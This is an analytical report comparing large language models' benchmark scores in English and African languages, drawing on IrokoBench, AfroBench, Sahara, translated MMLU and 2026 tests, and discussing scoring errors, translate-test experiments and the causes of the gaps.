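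GPT-4o's overall lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro, 59.6 to 58.5, comes almost entirely from reading comprehension. Without that task, the scores are 59.0 and 58.9. Gemini scored 52.7 on reading comprehension against GPT-4o's 69.2, but it also scored only 69.6 on the English reading questions in AfroBench-Lite, where the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7. Gemini can surely read English better than that. The scoring probably missed some of its correct replies, and if so, GPT-4o's overall lead is mostly a result of scoring errors.

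AfroBench-Lite has nearly the same languages in every task, which removes one of these problems. It still averages chrF for translation with accuracy for the other six tasks.

### Gaps in points and relative gaps

The gap to English can be measured in points or as a percentage of the English score, and the two numbers can be very different. Adelani and colleagues report that the gap between high-resource and African languages is "~45% on average" for all the LLMs they tested. In their table, the models average 62.8 for English and 33.9 for the African languages, a gap of 29 points, or 46% of the English score.

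Those two averages appear to leave out Gemini 1.5 Pro, since the mean of the other 15 LLMs matches both. With Gemini included, they would be 64.0 and 35.4, a relative gap of 45%. Many of the other models are small and open, so the 45% gap depends on the choice of models as much as on the languages.

GPT-4o alone scores 86.9 in English and 59.0 in African languages, a gap of 28 points or 32%. In points, this gap is almost the same as the average model's, but relative to the English score it is much smaller. The paper also gives GPT-4o's gap as "up to 28%", so it uses the percent sign for both point differences and relative differences. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the 45% in its headline (*IrokoBench uncovers a 45% performance gap between English and African languages in LLMs*) without mentioning that it was relative.

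Chance levels also distort relative gaps. On AfriMMLU, GPT-4o's relative gap between English and Ewe is 62%, and guessing every Ewe answer would raise it to only 71%. When the scores are corrected for guessing, the gap is 86%.

Hu and colleagues measure the gap in points but warn that scores aren't directly comparable where each language has its own test questions. On TyDi QA, for instance, XLM-R did well in Indonesian and Finnish, possibly because the Wikipedia passages in those languages were simpler.

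AfroBench's own figures don't agree with each other. In their introduction, Ojo and colleagues put the advantage of English over the African languages at more than 25 points for GPT-4o and more than 40 for Gemma 2 27B. Their AfroBench-Lite table gives smaller gaps:

| Model | English | African average | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 | 46% |
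| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 | 19% |

The averages in the table match its task scores, so 19 and 37 are the safer figures. The numbers in the introduction may come from an earlier set of results. Reading them as relative gaps doesn't explain the mismatch, because GPT-4o's relative gap would still be below 25%.

The gap can also shrink because the English score falls. GPT-4.1's gap is 5 points smaller than GPT-4o's, but its African average is only 1 point higher. The other 4 points come from a lower English score, including a drop from 88.0 to 71.4 on the multiple-choice knowledge questions. That drop may be another case of the scoring missing correct replies.

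Llama 4 Maverick has the smallest gap in the table because its English average includes the implausible 11.2% on those knowledge questions and 25% on reading comprehension. Without these two tasks, it averages 78.7 in English and 61.6 in the African languages, and the gap grows from 12 points to 17.

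## What the suites have found for African languages

The three suites' own results date from 2020 to 2025, and newer tests add results up to late 2026. Over that time, the strongest models' scores in Swahili and Yoruba came close to their English scores on some tasks. Recent results are scarce for smaller languages such as Ewe and Wolof, and models scored poorly in the older ones.

### XTREME (2020)

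In Hu and colleagues' first results, XLM-R, fine-tuned on English pairs, scored 71.2% on Swahili NLI and 88.7% on English. Random guessing would get a third of the questions right, and correcting for that gives about 57% and 83%.

XLM-R tagged Yoruba words poorly. Its training text included no Yoruba, so it could use only what it had learned from other languages.

By April 2021 the best average score on the XTREME leaderboard had risen from XLM-R's 68.2 to 81.4, with the largest gains in retrieval. That average covers all 40 languages, so it doesn't show whether models got better at Swahili or Yoruba.

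IrokoBench reuses 600 of XTREME's 5,010 Swahili NLI pairs, which allows a later comparison. On these pairs, Adelani and colleagues measured 73.3% for the encoder AfroXLMR-76L and 71.5% for GPT-4o in 2024. With 600 pairs, the margin of error is almost 4 points either way, so neither model is clearly better than XLM-R was four years earlier. Their English scores (88.2% and 89.2%) are also close to XLM-R's.

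### IrokoBench (2024)

IrokoBench showed large gaps between English and African languages for every capable model. The table gives each model's accuracy on the three tasks, averaged over 16 African languages, and its average accuracy in English on the same tasks.

| Model | NLI | Knowledge (AfriMMLU) | Maths (AfriMGSM) | African average | English average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
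| GPT-4o | 64.3 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 86.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 58.3 | 82.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.2 | 45.5 | 35.4 | 45.0 | 84.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus | 58.1 | 43.0 | 25.3 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.8 | 39.9 | 28.5 | 37.1 | 76.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.0 | 39.4 | 24.6 | 34.0 | 73.5 | 39.5 |
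| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.1 | 38.1 | 10.6 | 30.2 | 71.9 | 41.7 |
| Aya-101 | 51.5 | 29.7 | 4.6 | 28.6 | 39.3 | 10.7 |

OpenAI's models improved faster in African languages than in English. The average score rose by 29 points in African languages and 15 points in English from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Smaller models' scores dropped more between English and African languages. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 Turbo in English but was 8 points behind it in African languages.

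Aya-101 has by far the smallest gap between English and African languages because it is weak in English too. It solved only 10.8% of the English maths problems, so its 4.6% in African languages is weak evidence of how well it reads them. On NLI, which needs no arithmetic, it beat Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B.

The results also vary widely between languages. The last two columns below are averages over the three tasks, calculated from Adelani and colleagues' scores.

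| Language | GPT-4o, NLI | GPT-4o, knowledge | GPT-4o, maths | GPT-4o average | Gemma 2 27B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 75.9 | 62.2 |
| Hausa | 75.2 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| Sesotho | 71.8 | 67.4 | 60.8 | 66.7 | 41.2 |
| Shona | 71.3 | 67.6 | 58.4 | 65.8 | 41.9 |
| Xhosa | 72.0 | 70.2 | 52.4 | 64.9 | 39.7 |
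| Oromo | 71.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 27.4 |
| Igbo | 68.2 | 67.2 | 57.6 | 64.3 | 38.1 |
| Zulu | 67.5 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 64.3 | 41.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 68.0 | 64.2 | 60.4 | 64.2 | 37.7 |
| Amharic | 71.8 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 40.4 |
| Yoruba | 64.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 35.3 |
| Luganda | 69.8 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 58.1 | 32.6 |
| Lingala | 32.7 | 61.0 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Twi | 55.8 | 43.2 | 31.2 | 43.4 | 28.0 |
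| Wolof | 52.7 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Ewe | 45.0 | 33.6 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 25.6 |

GPT-4o averages between 58 and 67 in ten of the sixteen languages. It scores higher in Swahili and Hausa, and far lower in Twi, Wolof and Ewe. Its Lingala average is also below that range, but the Lingala NLI data look faulty.

GPT-4o led Gemma by only 3 or 4 points in Ewe, where both models did badly, by 14 points in Swahili, and by 37 points in Oromo, the largest gap. In 2024, the choice between a proprietary and an open model therefore mattered most to speakers of languages in the middle of the table.

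GPT-4o scored 78.8% on maths problems in Swahili, only 5 points below its English score, though with 250 problems the size of the gap could be partly luck. Its French score was lower, at 68.8%. GPT-4o surely reads French at least as well as Swahili, so the French score probably reflects a fault in the prompt or in how the scoring program read the numbers.

On the knowledge test, GPT-4o's gap to English depended heavily on the subject:

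| Subject | English | African average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 88 | 75.1 | Swahili, 87 | Ewe, 55 |
| International law | 90 | 66.9 | Swahili, 86 | Ewe, 36 |
| High-school geography | 93 | 55.6 | Swahili, 76 | Ewe, 25 |
| High-school microeconomics | 98 | 54.3 | Swahili, 82 | Wolof, 19 |
| Global facts | 67 | 48.0 | Kinyarwanda, 60 | Ewe, 32 |

Microeconomics was GPT-4o's best subject in English and its second worst in African languages. Elementary mathematics held up best, with scores of at least 70% in 13 of the 16 languages, but GPT-4o solved only about half of the AfriMGSM word problems. Adelani and colleagues suggest that the answer options make the multiple-choice version easier.

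### AfroBench (2025)

Ojo and colleagues ran twelve LLMs on AfroBench's wider range of tasks. GPT-4o scored highest at 59.6, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 58.5. The best open model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 47.7. The metrics differ between rows in this table, so the scores are best compared within a row.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 85.7 | 84.8 | 56.3 |
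| Topic classification | 74.8 | 76.7 | 62.4 |
| Intent detection | 74.0 | 74.3 | 33.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.2 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Sentiment | 68.0 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| Summarisation | 66.5 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| NLI | 64.3 | 62.0 | 42.8 |
| Hate speech | 63.5 | 62.1 | 45.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 62.8 | 60.8 | 55.1 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 60.4 | 57.6 | 40.5 |
| Accent restoration | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
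| Maths | 49.8 | 52.3 | 27.0 |
| Cross-lingual question answering | 43.4 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| Name-finding | 40.7 | 41.8 | 50.8 |
| Translation into English or French | 40.7 | 41.7 | 32.9 |
| Translation into African languages | 35.1 | 37.6 | 27.9 |

The proprietary models' lead was largest in intent detection, science questions, maths and NLI, and nearly as large in multiple-choice knowledge questions. It was about 5 points on sentiment and almost zero on accent restoration. Gemma did better than them on named-entity recognition and cross-lingual question answering, where answers must follow a strict format.

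The science questions have the highest scores, but they cover only six African languages, all with more resources than most of AfroBench's 64. Topic classification covers over fifty languages, and GPT-4o scored 74.8 on it in the full suite and 83.0 in AfroBench-Lite, which uses 14 languages.

AfroBench tested a few open models that had been further trained on African-language text, and most did badly. AfroLlama 8B averaged 19.3, compared with 28.6 for Llama 3 8B, the model it was built from. Lugha-Llama got 21.0 for African languages in AfroBench-Lite, but it also got only 31.3 in English and scored below chance on English reading comprehension, so it evidently had trouble with the prompts themselves. *AfriqueLLM* avoids this problem by putting worked examples in the prompt, because its models have had no training in following instructions.

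### AfroBench-Lite's later additions

The next table compares GPT-4o with three of the newer models that Ojo and colleagues added to AfroBench-Lite. Each cell gives the English score and then the average for the 14 African languages.

| Task | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | GPT-4.1 (2025) | Gemma 3 27B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 89.2 / 83.0 | 86.8 / 84.9 | 89.7 / 84.8 | 87.3 / 74.2 |
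| Intent detection | 86.2 / 78.4 | 87.6 / 82.5 | 87.8 / 84.4 | 79.6 / 55.2 |
| NLI | 89.2 / 66.3 | 87.0 / 66.5 | 88.5 / 67.5 | 65.5 / 51.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.3 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 56.8 | 73.9 / 64.8 | 93.4 / 62.4 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 88.0 / 63.1 | 80.8 / 57.8 | 71.4 / 60.2 | 74.2 / 44.4 |
| Maths | 88.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 67.5 | 82.4 / 59.9 | 87.6 / 47.5 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 85.1 / 66.0 | 79.7 / 66.5 | 81.0 / 67.0 | 79.5 / 52.6 |

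By 2025 the gap between English and African languages was small on two tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2 points lower in African languages than in English at sorting sentences by topic, and GPT-4.1 scored 3 points lower at recognising what a user wants. In maths, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o in African languages but still 25 points below its English score.

NLI scores in African languages did not change across successive proprietary models. Problems with the test may be part of the reason. The suspect Lingala data alone would lower each model's average by a couple of points.

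The reading comprehension results are hard to interpret because the scoring problem that probably affected Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to recur. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63% on the same English passages where the much smaller Gemma 3 27B scored 93%, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on African languages is probably too low as well.

Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scored 9 points higher in African languages than its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B (52.6 against 43.5), while the two models' English scores were about the same.

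### More languages, lower scores

AfroBench-Lite's 14 languages are among the best resourced in Africa. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* also summarises results from mSTEB, an evaluation built on the translation set FLORES and the tests derived from it. These datasets cover many more African languages than AfroBench-Lite and let the report compare world regions. The models evaluated were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

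African languages had the lowest average of any region on every task for all three models. On topic classification, the models averaged 60–75% in African languages and 85–88% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. On reading comprehension, the ranges were 61–77% and 87–93%.

The topic questions come from SIB-200, which AfroBench-Lite also uses. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83% and 85% in AfroBench-Lite, but neither exceeded 75% on the longer list of African languages. The prompts differ, but a drop of at least 8 points when smaller languages are added is consistent with the drop between AfroBench-Lite and the full AfroBench. The gap in topic classification has nearly closed for the 14 languages, but probably not for most of the rest.

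### Why the suites' own tables stop in 2025

The official results have not kept up with new models. In October 2025 the project page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still ranked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro highest. The *Readiness Report* appeared a year later, and its AfroBench-Lite table ends with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Money is a likely reason, since running the full suite is expensive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that AfroBench depends on time-limited credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI. IrokoBench drew on five short-term sources of support, including a Lacuna Fund grant and Oracle computing credits, and has no long-term arrangement for computing.

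Other groups run AfroBench-Lite, but their results aren't always comparable. *AfriqueLLM*'s scores, for example, can't go into the official table, partly because the paper uses SSA-COMET instead of chrF to score translation. Most evidence on current models comes from other tests.

### Knowledge questions in Swahili and Yoruba

AI developers often report multilingual ability with translated versions of MMLU, the English exam from which AfriMMLU takes its questions. Two versions matter here.

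**MMMLU** is OpenAI's translation of the MMLU test set. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), professional translators put it into 13 languages, although published results list 14. Swahili and Yoruba are the only ones native to sub-Saharan Africa. Each language has all 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, including professional law and medicine, which IrokoBench left out. The model gets no worked examples but can reason before it answers, and a program then searches the reply for that language's word for "Answer".

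**Global-MMLU** extends MMLU to 42 languages, including English. Shivalika Singh and colleagues released it in December 2024. They used professional translations, such as OpenAI's, for some languages and machine translation for others, with speakers correcting part of the machine output. Its African languages include Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba.

OpenAI described GPT-5's results on MMMLU as generally on par with those of its existing models. *GPT-5*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, reports that the reasoning version was marginally better than the earlier o3 in Swahili and Yoruba, and that the faster version was slightly worse than o3 in every language.

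Anthropic publishes more informative figures, but as percentages of each model's own English score. A Yoruba figure of 98.5% means that the model got 98.5% as many questions right in Yoruba as in English. The table combines Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page from November 2026 with the version online in October 2025. The GPT-4o row applies the same calculation to its AfriMMLU scores.

| Model | Test | Swahili | Yoruba |
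|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | MMMLU | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | MMMLU | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | AfriMMLU | 88.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | MMMLU | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | MMMLU | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.2% | 98.5% |

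GPT-4o's relative scores on AfriMMLU fall between those of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 on MMMLU. The results are similar even though AfriMMLU uses a different translation and covers only five subjects, which suggests that the two tests measure much the same thing in Swahili and Yoruba.

If a model scored 90% in English, Opus 4's relative score would put Yoruba at about 71%, a gap of 19 points. With Fable 5.2's relative score, the gap would be about 1.4 points. With 14,042 questions, the margin of error on each score is about half a point, so a 1.4-point gap would probably be real, though too small for most users to notice.

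Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from changes in the testing procedure. Anthropic switched from one translated MMLU to another, though the Swahili and Yoruba questions are probably similar or the same. It also ran the 2026 models with reasoning at the maximum effort setting, which many users won't choose. And it left out questions that the models didn't answer or that safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for any score. Fable 5.2's remaining Yoruba gap is about that large, so the last point or so of it is uncertain.

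None of these details could explain a rise from 79% to 98.5%. On translated exam questions, the strongest models now do almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. The gap is wider for smaller models, as in IrokoBench. Haiku 5.5, for example, scores 97.7% in French but 87.0% in Yoruba.

### The Sahara leaderboard

Recent models score much lower on Sahara, a separate suite. Ife Adebara and colleagues at the University of British Columbia worked with partners to build it from public datasets. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering 517 African languages, but only the language-identification task includes all of them. The next widest task, translation, covers 29.

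The suite's 16 tasks form four groups, and the overall score is the mean of the four group averages. These are some of the results that UBC NLP, the university's language-technology group, listed in March 2026:

| Model | Overall | Classification | Text generation | Multiple choice, comprehension and reasoning | Word tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7 | 52.7 | 18.2 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
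| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 | 48.2 | 15.7 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 11.1 | 75.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 10.3 | 73.6 | 61.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.8 | 47.3 | 10.6 | 60.5 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 12.0 | 52.4 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 | 48.1 | 11.1 | 51.0 | 34.1 |
| Command A | 29.9 | 38.6 | 10.4 | 45.6 | 25.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.1 | 44.4 | 8.2 | 43.2 | 16.5 |

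In Adebara and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o averages 10.2 on text generation, far below its averages for the other groups. The group names are inferred from their order in the paper, and the numbers are consistent with that order.

Gemini 3 Pro's 18.2 for text generation combines its scores on translation, paraphrase, summaries and headlines. These tasks are scored with BLEU or the similar metric ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text rather than the percentage of output that is right, so a good headline that uses different words from the reference can score close to zero. The classification average is low partly because it includes language identification, on which GPT-4o got only 20.6% in the paper. That task requires telling apart 517 languages, which is a very different skill from understanding a text in one of them.

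The 78.6 is the closest thing to an IrokoBench score for a 2026 model, because its task group includes AfriMMLU and AfriMGSM, along with reading comprehension and a question-answering task. GPT-4.1 scored 51.0 on the same group. But Sahara's procedure gives very different results from IrokoBench's on the same data. In Adebara and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o solved 17% of the AfriMGSM problems, compared with 53% in IrokoBench. On AfriMMLU, the paper gives Gemma 2 27B 77% and GPT-4o 70%, while in IrokoBench GPT-4o scored 60% and Gemma 40%. The paper used a random sample of 600 items per task, but sampling wouldn't produce differences that large.

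The leaderboard's scores also differ from the paper's for the same model. Gemma 2 27B scores 32.5 in the paper and 23.8 on the leaderboard. It is therefore safest to compare leaderboard scores only with each other. Without an English score, the gap with English can't be calculated.

On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores almost 20 points higher overall than GPT-4.1. Half of that lead comes from word tagging and a third from the multiple-choice and reasoning group, while classification adds about one point. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.1 below GPT-5. The lower scores may reflect how the models formatted their answers as much as what they understood.

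### Other tests from 2026

Three further studies tested GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on single tasks. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

*AfrIFact* is a fact-checking benchmark in which a model judges whether evidence supports a claim. In its news and culture part, GPT-5.2 averaged 82–83 in ten African languages and 98–99 in English when given the evidence, and about 80 and 98 without it. With evidence, Amharic scored highest of the African languages, at 89–90, and Swahili lowest, at 71–73. Swahili normally scores highest among African languages in these comparisons, so the Swahili claims may be harder. The 16-point gap to English is therefore a rough figure.

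**Grammar.** *AfriSUD* (2026) tests whether models can analyse sentences in nine African languages. With one example in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the right part of speech to 82.6% of words. It did worse at parsing, which requires finding the word that each word depends on, such as the verb for a subject. Gemini found the right one for 69.7% of words, and got both that word and the type of relation right for 51.9%. GPT-5.2 scored 56.5% and 39.9% on these two measures, and GPT-4o scored 46.1% and 28.9%. Most users never need a parse, but the results show that the models' command of these grammars is still patchy.

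**Scientific translation.** In one setting of *AfriScience-MT*, Gemini 3.1 averaged 55.6 over six African languages, translating in both directions, and GPT-4o averaged 51.9. These scores come from an automatic metric. Gemini's gains were uneven:

| Direction | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Yoruba | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| English to Amharic | 30.1 | 41.7 |
| English to Hausa | 61.1 | 62.0 |
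| English to Zulu | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 50.9 | 55.7 |
| Amharic to English | 55.2 | 64.9 |

Scores for translation into Yoruba were very low and didn't improve. This might be because the models' tone marks don't match those in the reference translations, or because of a lack of scientific vocabulary. A Yoruba speaker would need to rate the translations to settle this. The relative score in Yoruba on Global-MMLU is near-perfect, but there the model reads Yoruba and only has to choose a letter.

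### Where the gap has nearly closed

If a gap of 5 points or less counts as nearly closed, the evidence up to late 2026 supports this for three kinds of task:

- **Multiple-choice knowledge in Swahili and Yoruba**, with the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 qualify in both languages, at any plausible English score.
- **Topic classification and intent detection in large African languages**, with proprietary models from 2025. These averages cover up to 14 languages, and some of the individual languages may still be further behind.
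- **Maths word problems in Swahili**, where GPT-4o was already about 5 points behind English in 2024.

The gap was still wide in the latest results for several other tasks. In maths across AfroBench-Lite's 14 languages, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored more than 20 points lower than in English, and in NLI they scored about 21 points lower. GPT-5.2 scored about 16 points lower in fact-checking. The maths and NLI figures are from models released in early 2025. The maths gap has probably narrowed since then, because Claude's relative Yoruba score on translated MMLU rose by about 20 percentage points between Opus 4 and Fable 5.2. The suites' tables don't yet include a 2026 model that would confirm this.

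There is one encouraging sign for the languages that scored lowest on IrokoBench. GPT-5.2 scored about 79 in Wolof and 78–81 in Twi on *AfrIFact*'s claims with evidence, close to its average for all ten African languages. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 20 points below its African average in Wolof and 16 below in Twi on IrokoBench. The two tests are very different, so the comparison may overstate the progress.

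Ewe is not in *AfrIFact*, AfroBench-Lite or Anthropic's table. Its newest IrokoBench scores come from the 2024 models, the best of which solved fewer than one in ten of the maths problems.

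## Why scores differ between languages

GPT-4o solved 79% of IrokoBench's maths problems in Swahili and 9% of the same problems in Ewe. Researchers have proposed several causes: too little training text in the language, trouble reading the question, trouble reasoning in the language, a tokenizer that splits words into too many pieces, and government policies that keep a language out of schools and print. Experiments have tested the first three, mostly on small open models, and those on reading and reasoning cover almost no African language except Swahili. The evidence for tokenization and policy is correlational or descriptive.

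### The amount of training text

mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, and Hu and colleagues compared its score in each XTREME language with the number of Wikipedia articles in that language. The correlation was about 0.8 on most tasks but only about 0.35 on part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. XLM-R was trained on general web text, and its scores correlated less strongly with Wikipedia size.

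Word order may explain the weak result on tagging. In other languages, mBERT correctly tagged 51% of three-tag sequences that had occurred in the English fine-tuning data, but only 12% of those that had not. Having more Wikipedia articles in a language doesn't provide labelled examples of word orders that English lacks.

The 0.8 correlation between Wikipedia size and mBERT's scores may also reflect how closely languages are related to English. The largest Wikipedias are mostly in European languages, and mBERT did best on the Germanic, Romance and Slavic branches, which are related to English. Swahili and Yoruba have small Wikipedias and are unrelated to English, so the correlation can't separate the effect of having little text from the effect of being unrelated to English.

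AfroBench's comparison avoids much of this problem because all 14 of its languages are African. Ojo and colleagues plotted scores against the amount of web text in MADLAD. Swahili, with 2.4 gigabytes, scored highest, and Wolof, with 5 megabytes, scored lowest. MADLAD is a stand-in for the models' training data, since OpenAI and Google don't disclose how much of each language they used.

Scores don't rise smoothly with the amount of text available. Kinyarwanda has three times as much text as Yoruba, yet GPT-4o's IrokoBench averages for the two are within two points. The steep drop comes among the languages with the least text. Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof each have less than 50 million characters in MADLAD, and they are GPT-4o's five weakest languages, although Lingala's suspect NLI data is a large part of the reason it ranks so low.

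How much text a model needs in a language probably depends on the task. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Gemini 2.0 sorted sentences by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Kinyarwanda and Amharic have less than a third as much text in MADLAD as Swahili.

### Language policy

Adebara and colleagues argue that when governments run schools, courts and newspapers in English, French or Portuguese, people have little occasion to write in other languages, so models have little text to learn from. Nigeria's official language is English, and only three of its 512 indigenous languages have regional recognition. Tanzania has 118 indigenous languages, of which only Swahili is official.

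Only 45 of the 517 languages in Sahara have more than one dataset. These are generally official languages or ones that a large share of a country speaks. Amharic has eleven, Yoruba ten and Hausa nine.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is descriptive. It counts test sets rather than training text, and official languages also tend to have more speakers, who would produce more text under any policy. Official status doesn't guarantee much text either. Ghana recognises about ten languages for institutional use, including Twi and Ewe, which are two of the three lowest-scoring languages in IrokoBench. Adebara and colleagues themselves point out that recognition can be symbolic. The African Union, for example, made Swahili an official language but still publishes its website and documents in English and French.

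Kinyarwanda is a better example of how language policy may affect the amount of text in a language and its scores. Nearly everyone in Rwanda speaks it, the state uses it, and it has more text in MADLAD than Hausa, which has many more speakers. A stronger test would compare the amount of text and the scores for one language before and after a policy change.

### Translating the question into English

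A translate-test helps show whether a model failed because of the language or the task. The tester machine-translates the African-language questions into English and gives the model the translations. If the score rises, the model had the necessary knowledge or reasoning ability, but the language was an obstacle. If the score falls, the translation lost more than the model gained from working in English. A fall shows only that the model reads the language better than the translator does, not that it reads it well.

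Adelani and colleagues did this for all of IrokoBench with NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. The table gives average scores for the African languages before and after translation. Command-R is an open model from Cohere.

| Model | NLI | Knowledge (AfriMMLU) | Maths (AfriMGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 43.4 → 57.0 | 27.8 → 40.8 | 5.7 → 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.1 → 45.5 | 38.1 → 46.8 | 10.6 → 37.1 |
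| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.0 → 42.8 | 39.4 → 51.3 | 24.6 → 45.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.8 → 49.0 | 39.9 → 48.8 | 28.5 → 46.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.2 → 56.7 | 45.5 → 50.2 | 35.4 → 42.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.5 → 57.0 | 54.2 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3 → 52.1 | 60.0 → 54.1 | 52.6 → 42.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.4 → 49.9 | 60.2 → 53.1 | 55.4 → 44.3 |

Translating the questions into English with NLLB raised the scores of the open models and the weaker proprietary ones, most of all in maths. Gemma 2 27B rose from 28.5 to 46.1, so at least 17 points of its shortfall in maths came from the language. GPT-4o fell from 52.6 to 42.6, so on average it handled these languages better than NLLB did.

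The last six models in the maths column scored between 25% and 55% on the original questions, but between 42% and 46% after translation. Gemma gets 85.6% of the same problems right in English, so the translator seems to limit scores to about 45%.

Because IrokoBench's questions started out in English, the English score also shows roughly what a perfect translation would achieve. Dividing the translated score by the English score gives a rough estimate of how many maths problems came through translation in usable form:

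| Language | Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o | Share of English score after translation (Gemma, GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 80.0 → 70.8 | 68.8 → 70.0 | 83%, 83% |
| Swahili | 73.6 → 69.6 | 78.8 → 68.0 | 81%, 81% |
| Yoruba | 22.4 → 48.4 | 62.0 → 47.2 | 57%, 56% |
| Ewe | 7.6 → 30.0 | 8.8 → 23.6 | 35%, 28% |
| Wolof | 5.6 → 21.6 | 28.0 → 16.0 | 25%, 19% |

Two very different models get nearly the same percentages in the first three languages, which supports the idea that these numbers mostly measure the translation. The human translators who put the problems into each African language may also have caused some of the loss.

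Translating test questions into English can raise a system's score. In 2020, Hu and colleagues gave machine-translated questions to BERT-Large, an encoder trained only on English. It scored 76.8 on NLI, against 65.4 for mBERT on the original questions, and also beat mBERT on the other four tasks they compared. But BERT-Large is a bigger model than mBERT, so the result doesn't show how much mBERT lost by working in other languages.

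### Why the diagnosis fails for Wolof

On AfriMMLU in Wolof, Gemma 2 27B scored 30.4% on the original questions and 31.2% after NLLB translated them into English. It scored 75.6% on the English version of the same questions, so its low Wolof scores don't show that it lacks the knowledge to answer them. Adelani and colleagues attribute the low scores after translation to NLLB's poor Wolof. They are probably right, because Llama 3.1 70B also barely improved (31.6% to 32.8%) and GPT-4o fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. All of these scores except Gemma's in English are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

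Translation from Wolof raised Gemma's maths score by 16 points. Numbers usually survive a bad translation, and a model can sometimes guess what to do with them, but a question about microeconomics depends on exact terms.

GPT-4o solves 84% of the maths problems in English but only 28% in Wolof, so it has trouble with Wolof. Its score falls to 16% when NLLB first translates the Wolof problems into English, which shows only that NLLB handles Wolof even worse than GPT-4o does.

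The result is clearer for Ewe, the only African language for which translation raised GPT-4o's maths score. Translation also raised the model's AfriMMLU score in Ewe, from 33.6% to 43.8%. NLLB's Ewe translations are also weak, but they are good enough to show that GPT-4o could answer some questions in English that it couldn't answer in Ewe.

A rise in score is therefore informative with any translator, but a flat or falling score is hard to interpret unless the translator is good. Questions first written in Wolof have no English original to check against, so the tester would need a human translation.

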